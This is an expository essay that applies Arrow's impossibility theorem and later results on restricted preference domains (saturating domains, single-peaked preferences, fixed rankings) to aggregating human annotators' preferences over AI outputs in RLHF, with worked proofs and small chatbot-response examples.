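# Arrow-type impossibility results for aggregating stakeholder preferences over AI outputs

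## Arrow's theorem when the alternatives are AI outputs

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published his impossibility theorem, a result in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into collective decisions. The theorem concerns rules that combine each person's ranking of some alternatives into a single group ranking. Arrow listed a few conditions that seem modest and proved that no rule can meet them all when there are at least three alternatives and people may rank them in any way. He and his successors had elections, public projects and income distributions in mind. More recently, researchers have applied the theorem to the outputs of AI systems, since developers train these systems on the judgements of many people, who disagree. Economists have also proved later results that keep Arrow's conditions but allow only some preferences, and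 these results show when the impossibility still holds.

### How human comparisons reach the model

Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the process, which starts from a language model already trained on a large body of text. The developer samples pairs of responses to a prompt and asks human annotators which they prefer. Next, the developer fits a reward model, a function that gives every response a numerical score, so that the scores match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model until it tends to produce high-scoring responses. The usual justification assumes that annotators report one true reward function with some noise. If the annotators differ in what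 they value, there is no such function to estimate, and reward modelling becomes a form of preference aggregation, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) puts it.

The alternatives people rank depend on how the developer frames the problem. Annotators mostly see responses to a single prompt. A developer, however, releases a whole model, which reinforcement learning calls a policy, meaning a rule that sets the probability of each response to every prompt. One could treat policies as the alternatives, although Conitzer and colleagues think that asking people to rank every possible setting of a network's parameters would be conceptually intractable. If the system can answer each user differently, an alternative may also be a list with one output for each user, and a user may care about the whole list or only about her own entry. Aggregation properties that hold at one level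 need not hold at another. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* warns, for example, that a reward model with attractive aggregation properties may still lead to a policy without them.

Arrow's theorem applies to all of these in the same way, because it assumes nothing about what kind of thing the alternatives are. However, the kind of alternative affects which preferences people could plausibly have, and this will matter a good deal.

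### Three annotators and a cycle

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a medicine with unpleasant side effects. Response x gives a direct answer, response y lays out the considerations at length, and response z refers the user to a doctor. Three annotators rank them:

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y | z |
| 2 | y | z | x |
| 3 | z | x | y |

All three rankings are reasonable. Annotator 1 likes substance, annotator 2 is cautious, and annotator 3 is also cautious but dislikes long answers even more than risky ones. Suppose a majority vote decides between each pair of responses. Annotators 1 and 3 prefer x to y, annotators 1 and 2 prefer y to z, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer z to x, so each vote is two to one and the results form a cycle. Majority voting therefore gives no best response and no ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described this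 pattern in 1785.

A reward model cannot reproduce all three majority preferences, because it would have to score x above y, y above z, and z above x, which no three numbers can satisfy. Any scores the developer assigns will reverse at least one majority preference or treat it as a tie.

### The conditions

Condorcet and his contemporaries studied voting methods one by one, whereas Arrow asked which methods have certain properties. Those properties must therefore be stated exactly. The statements below follow *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2002), which surveys what happens to the theorem when preferences have economic structure.

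Let X be the set of alternatives and n the number of stakeholders, which is finite and at least two. Each stakeholder has a preference ordering of X that is complete (any two alternatives can be compared, with ties allowed) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z). A profile is a list of n such orderings, one per stakeholder, like the table above. The preference domain is the set of profiles that the rule must handle. A social welfare function assigns to every profile in the domain one social ranking, which must also be complete and transitive. Majority voting is therefore not a social welfare function on any domain that contains the annotators' cycle.

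Arrow's own domain is unrestricted, meaning that it contains every logically possible profile. Three alternatives have 13 orderings if ties count, so with three annotators the rule must cover 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles. Arrow chose this domain because the rule comes first and the information about preferences comes later. A developer is in much the same position when the training code is ready before the annotators have started work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out that the relevant variety is in what people might think of a fixed set of alternatives X, not in the alternatives themselves. For the medicine prompt, this means how annotators might rank x, y and z. The fact that the same code will process thousands of different prompts therefore doesn't make the domain unrestricted.

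Weak Pareto requires that if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the social ranking puts x strictly above y. If every annotator strictly prefers the response that fixes a bug in the user's code to the one that repeats it, the social ranking must put the response with the fix strictly higher.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that if each person's preference between x and y is the same in two profiles in the domain, the social ranking of x and y is also the same in both. Majority voting satisfies IIA, but the Borda count, which awards points by position, does not, as an example adapted from the encyclopedia shows. Four responses a, b, c and d earn four points for a first place, three for a second, two for a third and one for a last place. One annotator ranks them a, b, c, d and two others rank them b, a, c, d, so b gets 11 points and a gets 10. If the first annotator changes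 their ranking to a, c, d, b, then b drops to 9 points and a moves ahead with 10, even though every annotator's preference between a and b is unchanged.

IIA compares two sets of opinions about the same alternatives. People often confuse it with a different condition, about what happens when an alternative is added or removed. Arrow's illustration, an election in which a candidate dies after the polling, makes the two easy to confuse.

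Under non-dictatorship, there is no person whose strict preferences the social ranking always follows. A company that collected labels from a thousand annotators but let one senior employee's preferences decide every pair would violate this condition. The condition is weak, since a rule that gave all the power to two people could still satisfy it. On a restricted domain it can also be too strong. The encyclopedia's example is a committee of three that votes by majority, in which one member always adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest. An annotator who did this on a panel of three would be on the winning side whenever he had a strict preference, so he would formally be a dictator even though he only copies other people.

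### The theorem and how its proof works

By Arrow's theorem, no social welfare function satisfies Weak Pareto, IIA and non-dictatorship together if X has at least three alternatives and the domain is unrestricted. With only two responses to compare, majority voting meets every condition, because a cycle needs a third alternative.

The standard proof takes a rule that satisfies Weak Pareto and IIA and shows that it has a dictator by examining which groups can determine the social ranking. A group G is *decisive* for x over y if the social ranking puts x above y whenever all members of G strictly prefer x to y, whatever everyone else prefers. It is *almost decisive* for x over y if the social ranking puts x above y whenever all members of G strictly prefer x to y and everyone outside G strictly prefers y to x. Most of the proof is spent showing that, for such a rule, an almost decisive group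 is also decisive.

Suppose G is almost decisive for x over y, and let z be any third alternative. Consider a profile in which the members of G rank x over y over z, while everyone else ranks y above both x and z and orders those two in any way. The social ranking puts x above y, because G is almost decisive for x over y and everyone else ranks y above x. It puts y above z by Weak Pareto, because everyone does. By transitivity, it puts x above z. People outside G could rank x and z either way, and by IIA the social ranking of x and z depends only on how individuals rank those two, so G is decisive for x over z. A mirror-image profile, in which G ranks z over x over y and everyone else ranks both z and y above x, makes G decisive for z over y. Repeating these two steps makes G decisive for every pair of alternatives. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) calls this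 step field expansion.

The companion step is group contraction. Let G be decisive and have two or more members, and split it into two smaller groups, A and B. Consider this profile:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | y | z |
| B | y | z | x |
| Everyone outside G | z | x | y |

Everyone in G prefers y to z, so y is socially above z. Suppose first that x is socially above z. Only A prefers x to z, so by IIA A is almost decisive for that pair, and by field expansion it is decisive for all pairs. Now suppose instead that x is not socially above z. Then z is at least as high as x, and since y is above z, y is above x by transitivity. Only B prefers y to x, so B is decisive by the same argument. In both cases, a group smaller than G is decisive.

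Weak Pareto makes the whole population decisive. Because the population is finite, repeatedly narrowing it to a smaller decisive group must end with a single person, the dictator. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) reaches the same conclusion by showing that the decisive groups form an ultrafilter, a family of sets that on a finite population always includes a set with one member.

The profile in the contraction step is the three annotators' cycle with groups in place of individuals. The link between Arrow and Condorcet is formal. Majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions except transitivity, and *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) restates the theorem in those terms: any rule that meets the other conditions produces an intransitive result for some profile. According to *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026), D'Antoni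 proved this version directly for strict preferences, and Livson and Prokopenko extended his proof to preferences with ties.

Each step works only if the domain contains particular profiles. Field expansion needs profiles in which the members of G place z below y, and others in which they place z above x, while outsiders may hold any opinion of the remaining pair. Group contraction needs the cycle. Le Breton and Weymark make this point about economic problems, where such profiles may not exist, and it also holds for AI outputs. Suppose three responses differ only in length, and each annotator has an ideal length and likes a response less the further it is from that ideal. No annotator will rank the middle response last, but the cycle requires each response to be ranked last by someone, so the contraction step cannot be carried out. Other restrictions may leave all the necessary profiles in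 the domain, in which case they do not avoid the impossibility.

### A full ranking or a single winner

A chatbot has to give one answer, which does not obviously require ranking all the answers it could have given. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter that uses disagreement among RLHF annotators as a motivating case, distinguishes a social welfare function, which returns a ranking, from a social choice function, which returns one winning alternative. Giving up the ranking does not by itself remove the impossibility, because Arrow's theorem has a counterpart for rules that pick the best alternatives from whatever menu is available. The counterpart replaces transitivity with consistency between menus (if some of the winners from a large menu are also on a smaller one, exactly those alternatives win on the smaller one). IIA becomes the requirement that the choice from a menu depends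 only on preferences among the items on it. Le Breton and Weymark's version assumes that the rule must be able to choose from every pair and every triple of alternatives. A developer who only ever chose from one fixed menu could ignore both menu consistency and IIA and use the Borda count, for example, but developers who sample new candidate responses each time face different menus.

Most current practice already ranks outputs, because a reward model assigns each one a number. This gives a complete and transitive order, whether or not anyone wanted one. Reinforcement learning uses the lower parts of that order as well as the top, because during training the language model produces responses that no annotator ever compared, many of them poor, and the algorithm needs a score for each to tell which changes are improvements.

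Conitzer and colleagues sketch two ways to train on aggregated preferences, only one of which requires a collective ranking. In the first, a jury of annotators ranks several responses to a prompt, an explicit social welfare function merges their rankings, and the developer trains a reward model on the merged ranking. In the second, a learned model of individual evaluators predicts how each would rate the candidate responses, a voting rule picks a winner, and the developer trains the language model to imitate that winner, so the losing responses don't need to be ranked against each other.

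Arrow's later defence of transitivity is relevant to developers who choose outputs by elimination. He argued that a collective choice should not depend on the path by which people reach it, an idea Charles Plott formalised in 1973. Suppose a developer faces the annotators' cycle again and narrows the candidates down in rounds by majority vote. If the opening contests are x against y and y against z, then x and y go through, and x wins the final. If they are x against z and y against z, then z and y go through, and y wins. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, so the winner depends on which contests the developer schedules first.

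### How AI researchers have used the theorem

Mishra (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*. His alternatives are trajectory segments, which are short sequences of prompts and responses, and his stakeholders are "reinforcers", each with a complete and transitive ranking of the segments. He concludes that any voting rule satisfying Weak Pareto, IIA and transitivity violates non-dictatorship because it gives every decision to one reinforcer. He combines this result with a theorem by Amartya Sen about individual rights to argue that RLHF cannot align a system with everyone by democratic means. He recommends that developers publish their voting rule in the model card (the document that describes a model to the public) and build systems for particular groups of users instead of one system for everyone.

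Arrow's theorem is sound, but applying it here requires a premise that Mishra doesn't list. The theorem holds when the domain of rankings is unrestricted, or at least very varied, and he gives no argument that reinforcers' rankings are that varied. His set-up restricts them somewhat, because a reinforcer's reward for a segment is the sum of the rewards for its steps. Suppose four segments combine one of two opening exchanges with one of two follow-ups. A reinforcer who prefers the first opening when it is paired with the first follow-up must also prefer it when it is paired with the second, which rules out any ranking that violates this pattern. Quite possibly enough variety remains for the impossibility to hold, but showing this would require a stronger theorem than the one he cites.

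His proposal about model cards stands on firmer ground, since the choice of rule can decide everything. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, here with x, y and z as the alternatives:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | x, y, z |
| 4 | x, z, y |
| 9 | y, z, x |
| 4 | z, x, y |
| 2 | z, y, x |

Three well-known rules each put a different alternative first. The Borda count, with two points for a first place and one for a second, ranks z first with 25 points, then y with 24 and x with 20. Instant runoff eliminates z, which has the fewest first places, and x then beats y by 12 votes to 11, giving the order x, y, z. The majority preferences form a cycle, and ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority, x over y, which leaves the order y, z, x.

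Conitzer and colleagues mention Mishra's paper in a footnote but draw a more hopeful lesson from the theorem. They read the literature since Arrow as showing that a rule that works from rankings alone must weaken IIA to avoid dictators, oligarchies and people with vetoes. Relaxing transitivity instead can lead to oligarchies. Allan Gibbard showed that if strict social preference must be transitive but indifference need not be, every rule that satisfies the remaining conditions contains a group whose unanimous strict preference always prevails, and each member of that group can block any strict social preference that goes against their own.

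Weakening IIA is the more attractive option, and the condition was arguably too strict to begin with. The political scientist Gerry Mackie has objected that Arrow's "irrelevant" alternatives include ones that are plainly relevant. In the American presidential election of 2000, for example, voters' opinions of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot, might help us decide how to rank Bush and Gore. Similarly, an annotator who places five other responses between x and y has arguably given the developer more information than one who ranks x and y next to each other. The drawback is that the verdict on two responses then depends on people's opinions of the others in the comparison set, which the developer chooses in RLHF. This seems to me worth accepting in most cases, but it makes the sampling of responses part of the voting rule.

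Theorems about elections may not fit this setting at all. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a survey of voting rules and other mechanisms trained from data, calls Arrow-style impossibilities "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for RLHF. Drawing on Dai and Fleisig (2024), An and Du observe that an election has a short list of separate candidates, while a language model's possible outputs form a vast, structured space, and that the model changes as feedback comes in. They still value the theorems as a warning that no aggregation rule will have every desirable property.

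A large output space does not by itself avoid Arrow's theorem, which covers any X with three or more members, including infinite sets. More alternatives only mean more triples on which a cycle could occur. But if similar responses get similar judgements, or if everyone who likes one kind of answer also likes a certain other kind, some profiles cannot occur, and the proof may lose a step it needs. So An and Du's caution is right but does not settle whether the impossibility holds. That depends on whether the preferences stakeholders can actually have still include the profiles used in field expansion and group contraction.

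## Saturating domains: how a local dictator becomes a general one

To find out whether Arrow's conclusion survives a restriction on preferences, economists usually use the local approach. They apply Arrow's theorem to small sets of alternatives on which preferences are still unrestricted, which gives a dictator over each set, and then show that all these dictators are the same person. This is shorter than going back through Arrow's proof to check that every profile it uses is still in the domain.

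Under IIA, the social ranking of x, y and z depends only on how people rank those three, so any rule for a thousand responses contains a smaller rule for x, y and z. If people may rank these three in any way, Arrow's theorem applies to the smaller rule, no matter how tightly the domain restricts opinions about the other 997.

Arrow at first underestimated how much variety in preferences his theorem needs. In the 1951 edition of his book, he required only that everyone be free to rank one set of three alternatives in any order. *Arrow on domain conditions* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2019) recounts that Julian Blau discovered in 1957 that this is too little when there are more than three alternatives, and that he repaired the theorem by requiring the same freedom for every set of three. Arrow's second edition, in 1963, assumed an unrestricted domain. Blau's condition is sufficient, but the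 theorem also holds under weaker ones.

### Trivial pairs, free triples and chains

The earlier question about the medicine had three responses: a direct answer x, a long answer y and a referral to a doctor z. Suppose a fourth response v repeats x but breaks off mid-sentence. If everyone strictly prefers x to v but may otherwise rank the four responses in any way, 31 of the 75 possible orderings (counting ties) remain, so the restriction removes more than half.

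This domain is *common*, because every annotator has the same 31 admissible rankings. The annotators' rankings also vary independently, meaning that one annotator's choice never limits another's. Le Breton and Weymark assume this independence throughout their treatment of saturating domains. Independence would fail if annotators copied each other's answers.

A pair of alternatives is *trivial* if at least one person can rank it in only one way. Here {x, v} is trivial and the other five pairs are nontrivial. A *free triple* is a set of three alternatives that every person may rank in all 13 possible ways, whatever the others' rankings. The set {x, y, z} is a free triple, since an annotator can rank those three in any way and put v at the bottom. The set {y, z, v} is also free, since an annotator can put x at the top and rank the other three in any way. The other two sets of three contain both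 x and v, so neither is free.

| Pair | Trivial? | Free triples that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | No | {x, y, z} |
| x, z | No | {x, y, z} |
| y, z | No | {x, y, z} and {y, z, v} |
| y, v | No | {y, z, v} |
| z, v | No | {y, z, v} |
| x, v | Yes | None |

Two pairs are *strongly connected* if together they make up a free triple, and so share exactly one alternative. They are *connected* if a sequence of pairs leads from one to the other, with each pair strongly connected to the next. For example, {x, y} and {z, v} have no alternative in common, but the sequence {x, y}, {y, z}, {z, v} connects them because {x, y, z} and {y, z, v} are free triples. The two pairs are connected even though annotators can't rank all four responses freely.

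A domain is *saturating* if it has at least two nontrivial pairs and any two nontrivial pairs are connected. The domain in the table is saturating, because both free triples contain {y, z} and every nontrivial pair belongs to one of them. An unrestricted domain with three or more alternatives is saturating too, since all its triples are free.

### The theorem and its proof

Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite (1979), in *Social welfare functions when preferences are convex, strictly monotonic, and continuous*, introduced saturating domains to study choices between public goods. They proved that if a domain is common and saturating, every social welfare function that satisfies IIA and Weak Pareto has a dictator. Arrow's theorem is the special case with unrestricted preferences.

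The four responses illustrate the proof. Arrow's theorem applies to each free triple, so somebody is a dictator on {x, y, z} and somebody is on {y, z, v}. Suppose these were two different people, Ana and Ben. Both would then decide between y and z. Because their rankings vary independently, the domain contains a profile in which Ana strictly prefers y to z and Ben strictly prefers z to y. The social ranking would have to put y strictly above z and z strictly above y, which is impossible. Ana and Ben must therefore be the same person.

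The same argument applies in a larger domain. Any two nontrivial pairs are connected, meaning that a sequence of free triples runs from one pair to the other, and each triple shares two alternatives with the next. Whoever dictates on the first triple also dictates on the second, and so on to the last, however long the sequence is. The same person therefore dictates on every nontrivial pair.

Trivial pairs such as {x, v} need a separate argument because no free triple contains them. Each person can rank a trivial pair in only one way, and because the domain is common, that ranking is the same for everyone. If everyone strictly prefers x to v, Weak Pareto puts x above v, which agrees with the dictator's preference. If everyone is indifferent, the dictator has no strict preference that the social ranking must follow. So the person who decides the nontrivial pairs is a dictator over the whole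 set.

Neighbouring triples must share two alternatives. If they shared only one, Ana could dictate on one triple and Ben on the other without conflict, because no pair of alternatives would belong to both.

### When everyone ranks a harmful response last

We now replace the broken-off response with a harmful one, h, which tells the user to double the dose. All annotators rank h strictly below x, y and z, and they may rank those three in any way. This restates an example from Le Breton and Weymark's survey in terms of responses.

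The restriction leaves only 13 of the 75 orderings and, with three annotators, only 2,197 of 421,875 profiles, or about 0.5 per cent. But {x, y, z} is still a free triple, its three pairs are the only nontrivial pairs, and each is connected to the others. The domain is common and saturating, so any rule that satisfies IIA and Weak Pareto has a dictator.

Adding more harmful responses would not change this if everyone ranked them in the same order below the rest. People may agree completely about what a chatbot must never write and still face Arrow's problem when ranking the other answers. The share of possible profiles that a restriction removes is therefore a poor guide to whether it helps.

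### A domain that is not saturating and still has a dictator

The theorem's converse is false. Another of the survey's examples shows that a domain that is not saturating can still force a dictator on any rule that satisfies IIA and Weak Pareto. Let p and q be two responses that give the same advice, but only p cites a source. Annotators who ignore sources are indifferent between p and q. Those who care about sources strictly prefer p to q and always rank a third response, r, strictly between them. A fourth response, s, can be ranked anywhere. The restriction is contrived but makes the logic easy to follow.

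The pair {p, q} is nontrivial because people can rank it in two ways. However, the domain doesn't allow anyone to prefer q to p, so no free triple contains both, and the pair isn't connected to any other. The domain is therefore not saturating. The sets {p, r, s} and {q, r, s} are both free triples, since an annotator who is indifferent between p and q can rank either set in any way. Both contain r and s, so the same person is a dictator on each. Whenever she strictly prefers p to q, she also prefers p to r and r to q. The social ranking matches hers on those two pairs, so by transitivity it puts p above q. She is therefore a dictator over all four responses, even though {p, q} isn't connected to any other pair.

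So a developer who finds that the annotators' domain isn't saturating has not yet shown that a non-dictatorial rule is possible. *Characterization of Domains Admitting Nondictatorial Social Welfare Functions and Nonmanipulable Voting Procedures* (Kalai and Muller, 1977) gives exact conditions for a domain to allow one. Le Breton and Weymark leave this line of research out of their survey because economists know little about its implications for economic problems. Some of the work also assumes that nobody is ever indifferent or that the set of alternatives is finite. Saturation is a cruder test but easier to apply. One lists the nontrivial pairs, then the free triples, and then looks for chains, which is often the hardest part.

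### Acceptable and unacceptable answers

Suppose there are six responses, three acceptable (a₁, a₂, a₃) and three unacceptable (b₁, b₂, b₃). Each annotator ranks every acceptable response strictly above every unacceptable one, but may rank the responses within each class in any order, with ties allowed. Each annotator then has 13 × 13 = 169 admissible rankings out of 4,683.

Both classes are free triples, but no chain connects them. A chain from {a₁, a₂} to {b₁, b₂} would need a free triple with members from both classes, and there is none, because every pair that mixes the classes is trivial. The two classes can therefore have different dictators. For example, Ana's ranking can decide the order of the acceptable responses and Ben's the order of the unacceptable ones, while the social ranking places all the acceptable responses above all the unacceptable ones.

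This rule meets Arrow's conditions. Weak Pareto holds because everyone agrees on how to rank responses from different classes, and any unanimous preference within a class includes that of the person who decides it. IIA holds because the social ranking of any pair depends on at most one person's ranking of that pair. The social ranking is also transitive. Three responses from one class keep the order that Ana or Ben gave them, and if two come from one class and one from the other, the two are both above the third or both below it. Neither Ana nor Ben is a dictator over all six responses. The domain is thus *Arrow-consistent*, meaning that some social welfare function on it satisfies IIA, Weak Pareto and non-dictatorship.

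This doesn't seem like much of an escape. Arrow's theorem still applies within each class, so each class must have a dictator, and the developer can choose only who the dictators are. With a thousand annotators, there are a million ways to fill the two positions, 999,000 of which use two different people, but none lets two annotators share the decision about the acceptable answers. If the chatbot gives the user the highest-ranked response, that response is always one of Ana's favourites. Ben's rankings may affect the scores that bad outputs receive during training, but never which answer comes first.

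Suppose everyone also agrees that b₁ is better than b₂ and b₂ better than b₃. Each annotator now has only 13 admissible rankings, and the only nontrivial pairs are those among the acceptable responses. The domain is now saturating, so the theorem applies and Ana is a dictator. The rule hasn't changed, and the social ranking of the acceptable responses still follows Ana. She was not a dictator earlier only because she and Ben could disagree about the unacceptable responses.

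This arrangement lets Ana and Ben decide instead of combining the views of a thousand annotators. It could still be a sensible division of labour in a company if, for example, Ana is an editor who knows what a helpful answer looks like and Ben is a safety specialist who knows which bad answers are worst.

If the six responses instead fell into three agreed classes of two, there would be no free triples. A majority vote could settle the order within each class, with a tie counting as social indifference. The result would always be transitive, since two responses can't form a cycle and everyone agrees on the order of the classes. This rule satisfies IIA, Weak Pareto and non-dictatorship, and it treats all annotators equally. So agreement on broad classes of quality can remove the impossibility, provided no class has three responses that people may rank freely. Labels such as "acceptable" and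 "unacceptable" will rarely divide a language model's outputs that finely.

### Fixed and opposite views of one response

The last step of the proof by Kalai and colleagues uses the assumption that everyone has the same admissible rankings. Without that assumption, a person who decides every nontrivial pair may still lose on the trivial ones.

Two annotators, Ana and Ben, rank four responses to the medicine question: x, y, z and a refusal, w. Ana thinks chatbots should never discuss medicines, so she always ranks w first. Ben thinks a refusal is useless, so he always ranks it last. Each may rank x, y and z in any way. The domain is saturating because {x, y, z} is a free triple and every pair that contains w is trivial. It isn't common, because Ana and Ben have different admissible rankings.

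In Le Breton and Weymark's rule for this situation, Ana decides the order of x, y and z, and w always comes last. Weak Pareto places no constraint on w, because Ana and Ben never agree about it. Neither is a dictator, since Ana loses every comparison that involves w and Ben has no say over the other three responses. The rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. According to the survey, this example resembles the one Blau used to show that Arrow's original theorem was incorrect.

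The survey then proves a weaker theorem for saturating domains that need not be common. If a rule satisfies IIA and Weak Pareto on such a domain, one person is a dictator on every nontrivial pair. The proof uses only the steps about free triples and chains, which do not require people to have the same admissible rankings. However, every triple in a chain must be free for everybody. If the triples that connect two pairs for Ana are not free for Ben, the domain may fail to be saturating even though each annotator's own set of rankings would pass the test.

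The theorem leaves Ana and Ben very few options. One of them must decide the order of x, y and z. Since neither ever changes their mind about w, IIA fixes the social ranking of w against each of the others once and for all. The refusal can't have a fixed place between two of the other responses, say below x and above y, because x would then always be above y whatever the decider preferred. Fixed ties fail for a similar reason. So w is either always first or always last. Apart from what happens when the decider is indifferent, this leaves four possible rules:

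| Who decides x, y and z | Refusal always first | Refusal always last |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana is a dictator | No dictator |
| Ben | No dictator | Ben is a dictator |

The two rules without a dictator avoid the impossibility only because the annotator who decides the rest of the ranking is overruled on the place of w. The other annotator gains little influence, since that annotator's opinion of w was fixed and known in advance, and their other preferences can at most break ties. If Ana decides and the refusal comes last, the user always sees one of her favourites among x, y and z, so Ben doesn't control which acceptable answer wins. If Ben decides and the refusal comes first, the user always sees the refusal, whatever his rankings.

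Barberà and colleagues similarly conclude that, across the wider literature, the rules that avoid full dictatorship are generally quite unattractive because they keep partial dictators. Dictatorial power can also vary in scope, and *Social choice trade-off results for conditions on triples of alternatives* (Campbell and Kelly, 2015) quantifies the trade-off between that scope and the extent to which triples in the domain are free.

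Even this limited escape depends on w being unusually isolated. *Social Welfare Functionals on Restricted Domains and in Economic Environments* (Bordes, Hammond and Le Breton, 2004) gives a stronger saturation condition that rules it out. If someone prefers a to b and the pair {a, b} is trivial, the condition requires a third alternative, c, that forms a nontrivial pair with each of them. The domain must also allow this person to rank c between a and b without changing anyone's preference between a and b.

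The person who decides the nontrivial pairs can then decide {a, b} as well. When she ranks a above c and c above b, the social ranking does too, so it puts a above b. IIA extends this to every profile in which each person ranks a and b as before, wherever they place c. Ana can't use this argument to move the refusal up, because every pair containing w is trivial and no response can serve as c. If the annotators' rankings of w against x were fixed but their rankings of w against y and z could vary, such a response might exist.

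### When one ranking never changes

Ana and Ben had fixed views about only one response, but *The limitations of the Arrovian consistency of domains with a fixed preference* (Nguyen, 2019) considers the case where one voter's entire ranking is fixed and everyone else may have any ranking. Nguyen notes that the fixed ranking could also represent an objective comparison of the alternatives, so the analysis would cover a developer who counts a written rubric as one voter alongside its annotators.

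Domains of this kind are Arrow-consistent as long as the fixed ranking isn't a tie among all the alternatives, a result Nguyen credits to an earlier theorem by Sakai and Shimoji. A suitable rule divides the fixed ranking into an upper and a lower block. One annotator decides the order within a block that has at least two members, and everything else follows the rubric. The rule is transitive for the same reason as the one with acceptable and unacceptable answers.

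Nguyen also shows how to let every voter decide at least one pair. If the fixed ranking has no ties, 2n − 1 responses are enough for n voters, including the rubric. With three voters and five responses, the rubric's first choice stays on top, one annotator orders the rubric's second and third choices, and the other annotator orders its fourth and fifth. The rubric's ranking determines the other eight of the ten pairs.

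Nguyen's main theorem shows that under any rule that satisfies Arrow's conditions on these domains, for every set of three responses, either the fixed ranking settles at least one pair or a single person settles all three pairs. So several annotators can influence the order of three responses only if the rubric decides part of it.

A developer might accept this and let the annotators vote by majority within each block of two, which would be fairer than letting one person decide each block. But with 1,999 responses arranged this way, the rubric would still settle all but 999 of almost two million pairs.

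## Shared outputs: which kinds of preference are rich enough

When one output or one model serves everybody, all stakeholders rank the same alternatives, and each may care about any aspect of them. Economists call such alternatives public because everyone receives the same one, as with street lighting. Preferences over public alternatives usually have some structure, but Le Breton and Weymark find that this structure typically does not remove enough profiles to avoid a dictator, except when the alternatives lie on a single scale and everyone has a favourite point on it.

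### One scale

Suppose responses differ only in how cautious they are, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each annotator has an ideal level of caution and prefers the nearer of two responses on the same side of it. Such preferences are *single-peaked*. They need not be symmetric, so an annotator whose ideal is 5 may prefer a response at 9 to one at 4. Annotators must agree on which responses are more cautious, but they may disagree about how much caution is best.

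If three responses x, y and z are in increasing order of caution, and everyone strictly prefers y to at least one of the other two, then 7 of the 13 possible orderings remain. No triple is free, so the domain isn't saturating, but we still need to find a rule that works.

In 1948 Duncan Black showed that if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting gives a complete and transitive ranking. To see why, take three responses x, y and z, with y in the middle, and suppose nobody is indifferent between any of them. Anyone who prefers x to y must also prefer y to z, since otherwise y would be last, which single-peaked preferences rule out. So if a majority prefers x to y, the same majority ranks all three in the order x, y, z. If a majority prefers z to y, it ranks them z, y, x. If neither holds, y beats both of the others. There is no cycle in any of these cases.

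The majority's favourite is the median of the annotators' ideals. If five annotators have ideals of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, the last three prefer a response at 5 to anything less cautious, and the first three prefer it to anything more cautious.

With an even number of voters, ties can make the majority preference intransitive. If one annotator ranks the responses x, y, z and another ranks them y, z, x, then x ties with both y and z, but y beats z by two votes to none. Generalised median rules avoid this by adding n − 1 *phantom voters*, whose preferences the developer fixes in advance, to the n real ones. The total is then odd, so Black's result applies. IIA holds because the rule still compares responses pair by pair, and Weak Pareto holds because the real voters outnumber the phantoms. The rule also treats all real voters alike.

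The phantoms let a developer build in a default. Suppose two annotators have ideals of 3 and 7, where higher numbers mean more caution. With one phantom whose ideal is 5, the top response is at 5. If the phantom always prefers more caution, the top response is at 7. With n annotators, n − 1 such phantoms always put the most cautious annotator's ideal first. This rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, including non-dictatorship, because any annotator could be the most cautious.

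*Arrow's Theorem in Spatial Environments* (Ehlers and Storcken, 2002) describes every rule that satisfies IIA and Weak Pareto when the alternatives fill a whole line and people may have any single-peaked preferences. In Arrow's proof, a group that is decisive for one pair becomes decisive for all of them. Here that power spreads in only one direction. A group that can put x above a more cautious y can also put x above a still more cautious z, but it doesn't gain the power to put z above x. Each group therefore has a threshold on the caution scale, above which it can insist on less caution and below which everyone else can insist on more. Under majority voting, the threshold is at the bottom of the scale for groups with more than half the voters and at the top for groups with fewer than half.

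*Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies the same idea to benchmarks, where the "voters" are metrics that rank AI models. It looks for possibility results when those rankings are single-peaked or otherwise restricted.

A single human annotator whose ranking is not single-peaked can be enough to bring the cycle back. In the question about the medicine, the direct answer x is the least cautious, the long answer y is in the middle, and the referral z is the most cautious. Annotators 1 and 2 have single-peaked rankings on this scale. Annotator 3's ranking also depends on length. He ranks y last because he dislikes long answers, so his ranking is not single-peaked, and the three majority preferences form a cycle.

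### Two scored features

Now suppose every output has a score for helpfulness and another for safety, and each annotator ranks outputs by a weighted sum of the two. The weights are positive and add up to one, so nobody wants a lower score on either feature. The table gives the totals for three outputs and three annotators:

| Weight on helpfulness | A (9, 2) | B (6, 6) | C (1, 9) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
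| 0.2 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 7.4 | C, B, A |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 | B, A, C |
| 0.9 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 1.8 | A, B, C |

B beats A and C by two votes to one each, and A beats C by the same margin. The majority ranking is therefore B, A, C, which is also the ranking of the annotator with the median weight.

Each pair of outputs in the table has a threshold weight at which an annotator is indifferent, and annotators with a higher weight prefer the more helpful output. The thresholds are about 0.38 for B against C, 0.47 for A against C, and 0.57 for A against B. If the number of annotators is odd and the annotator with the median weight strictly prefers one output to another, more than half of the annotators share that preference. The social ranking can therefore always follow the median annotator's ranking. It is transitive because it is one person's ranking, and it satisfies IIA because the number of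 annotators on each side of a pair's threshold determines which side the median is on. Nobody is a dictator, since a different person may have the median weight in another profile.

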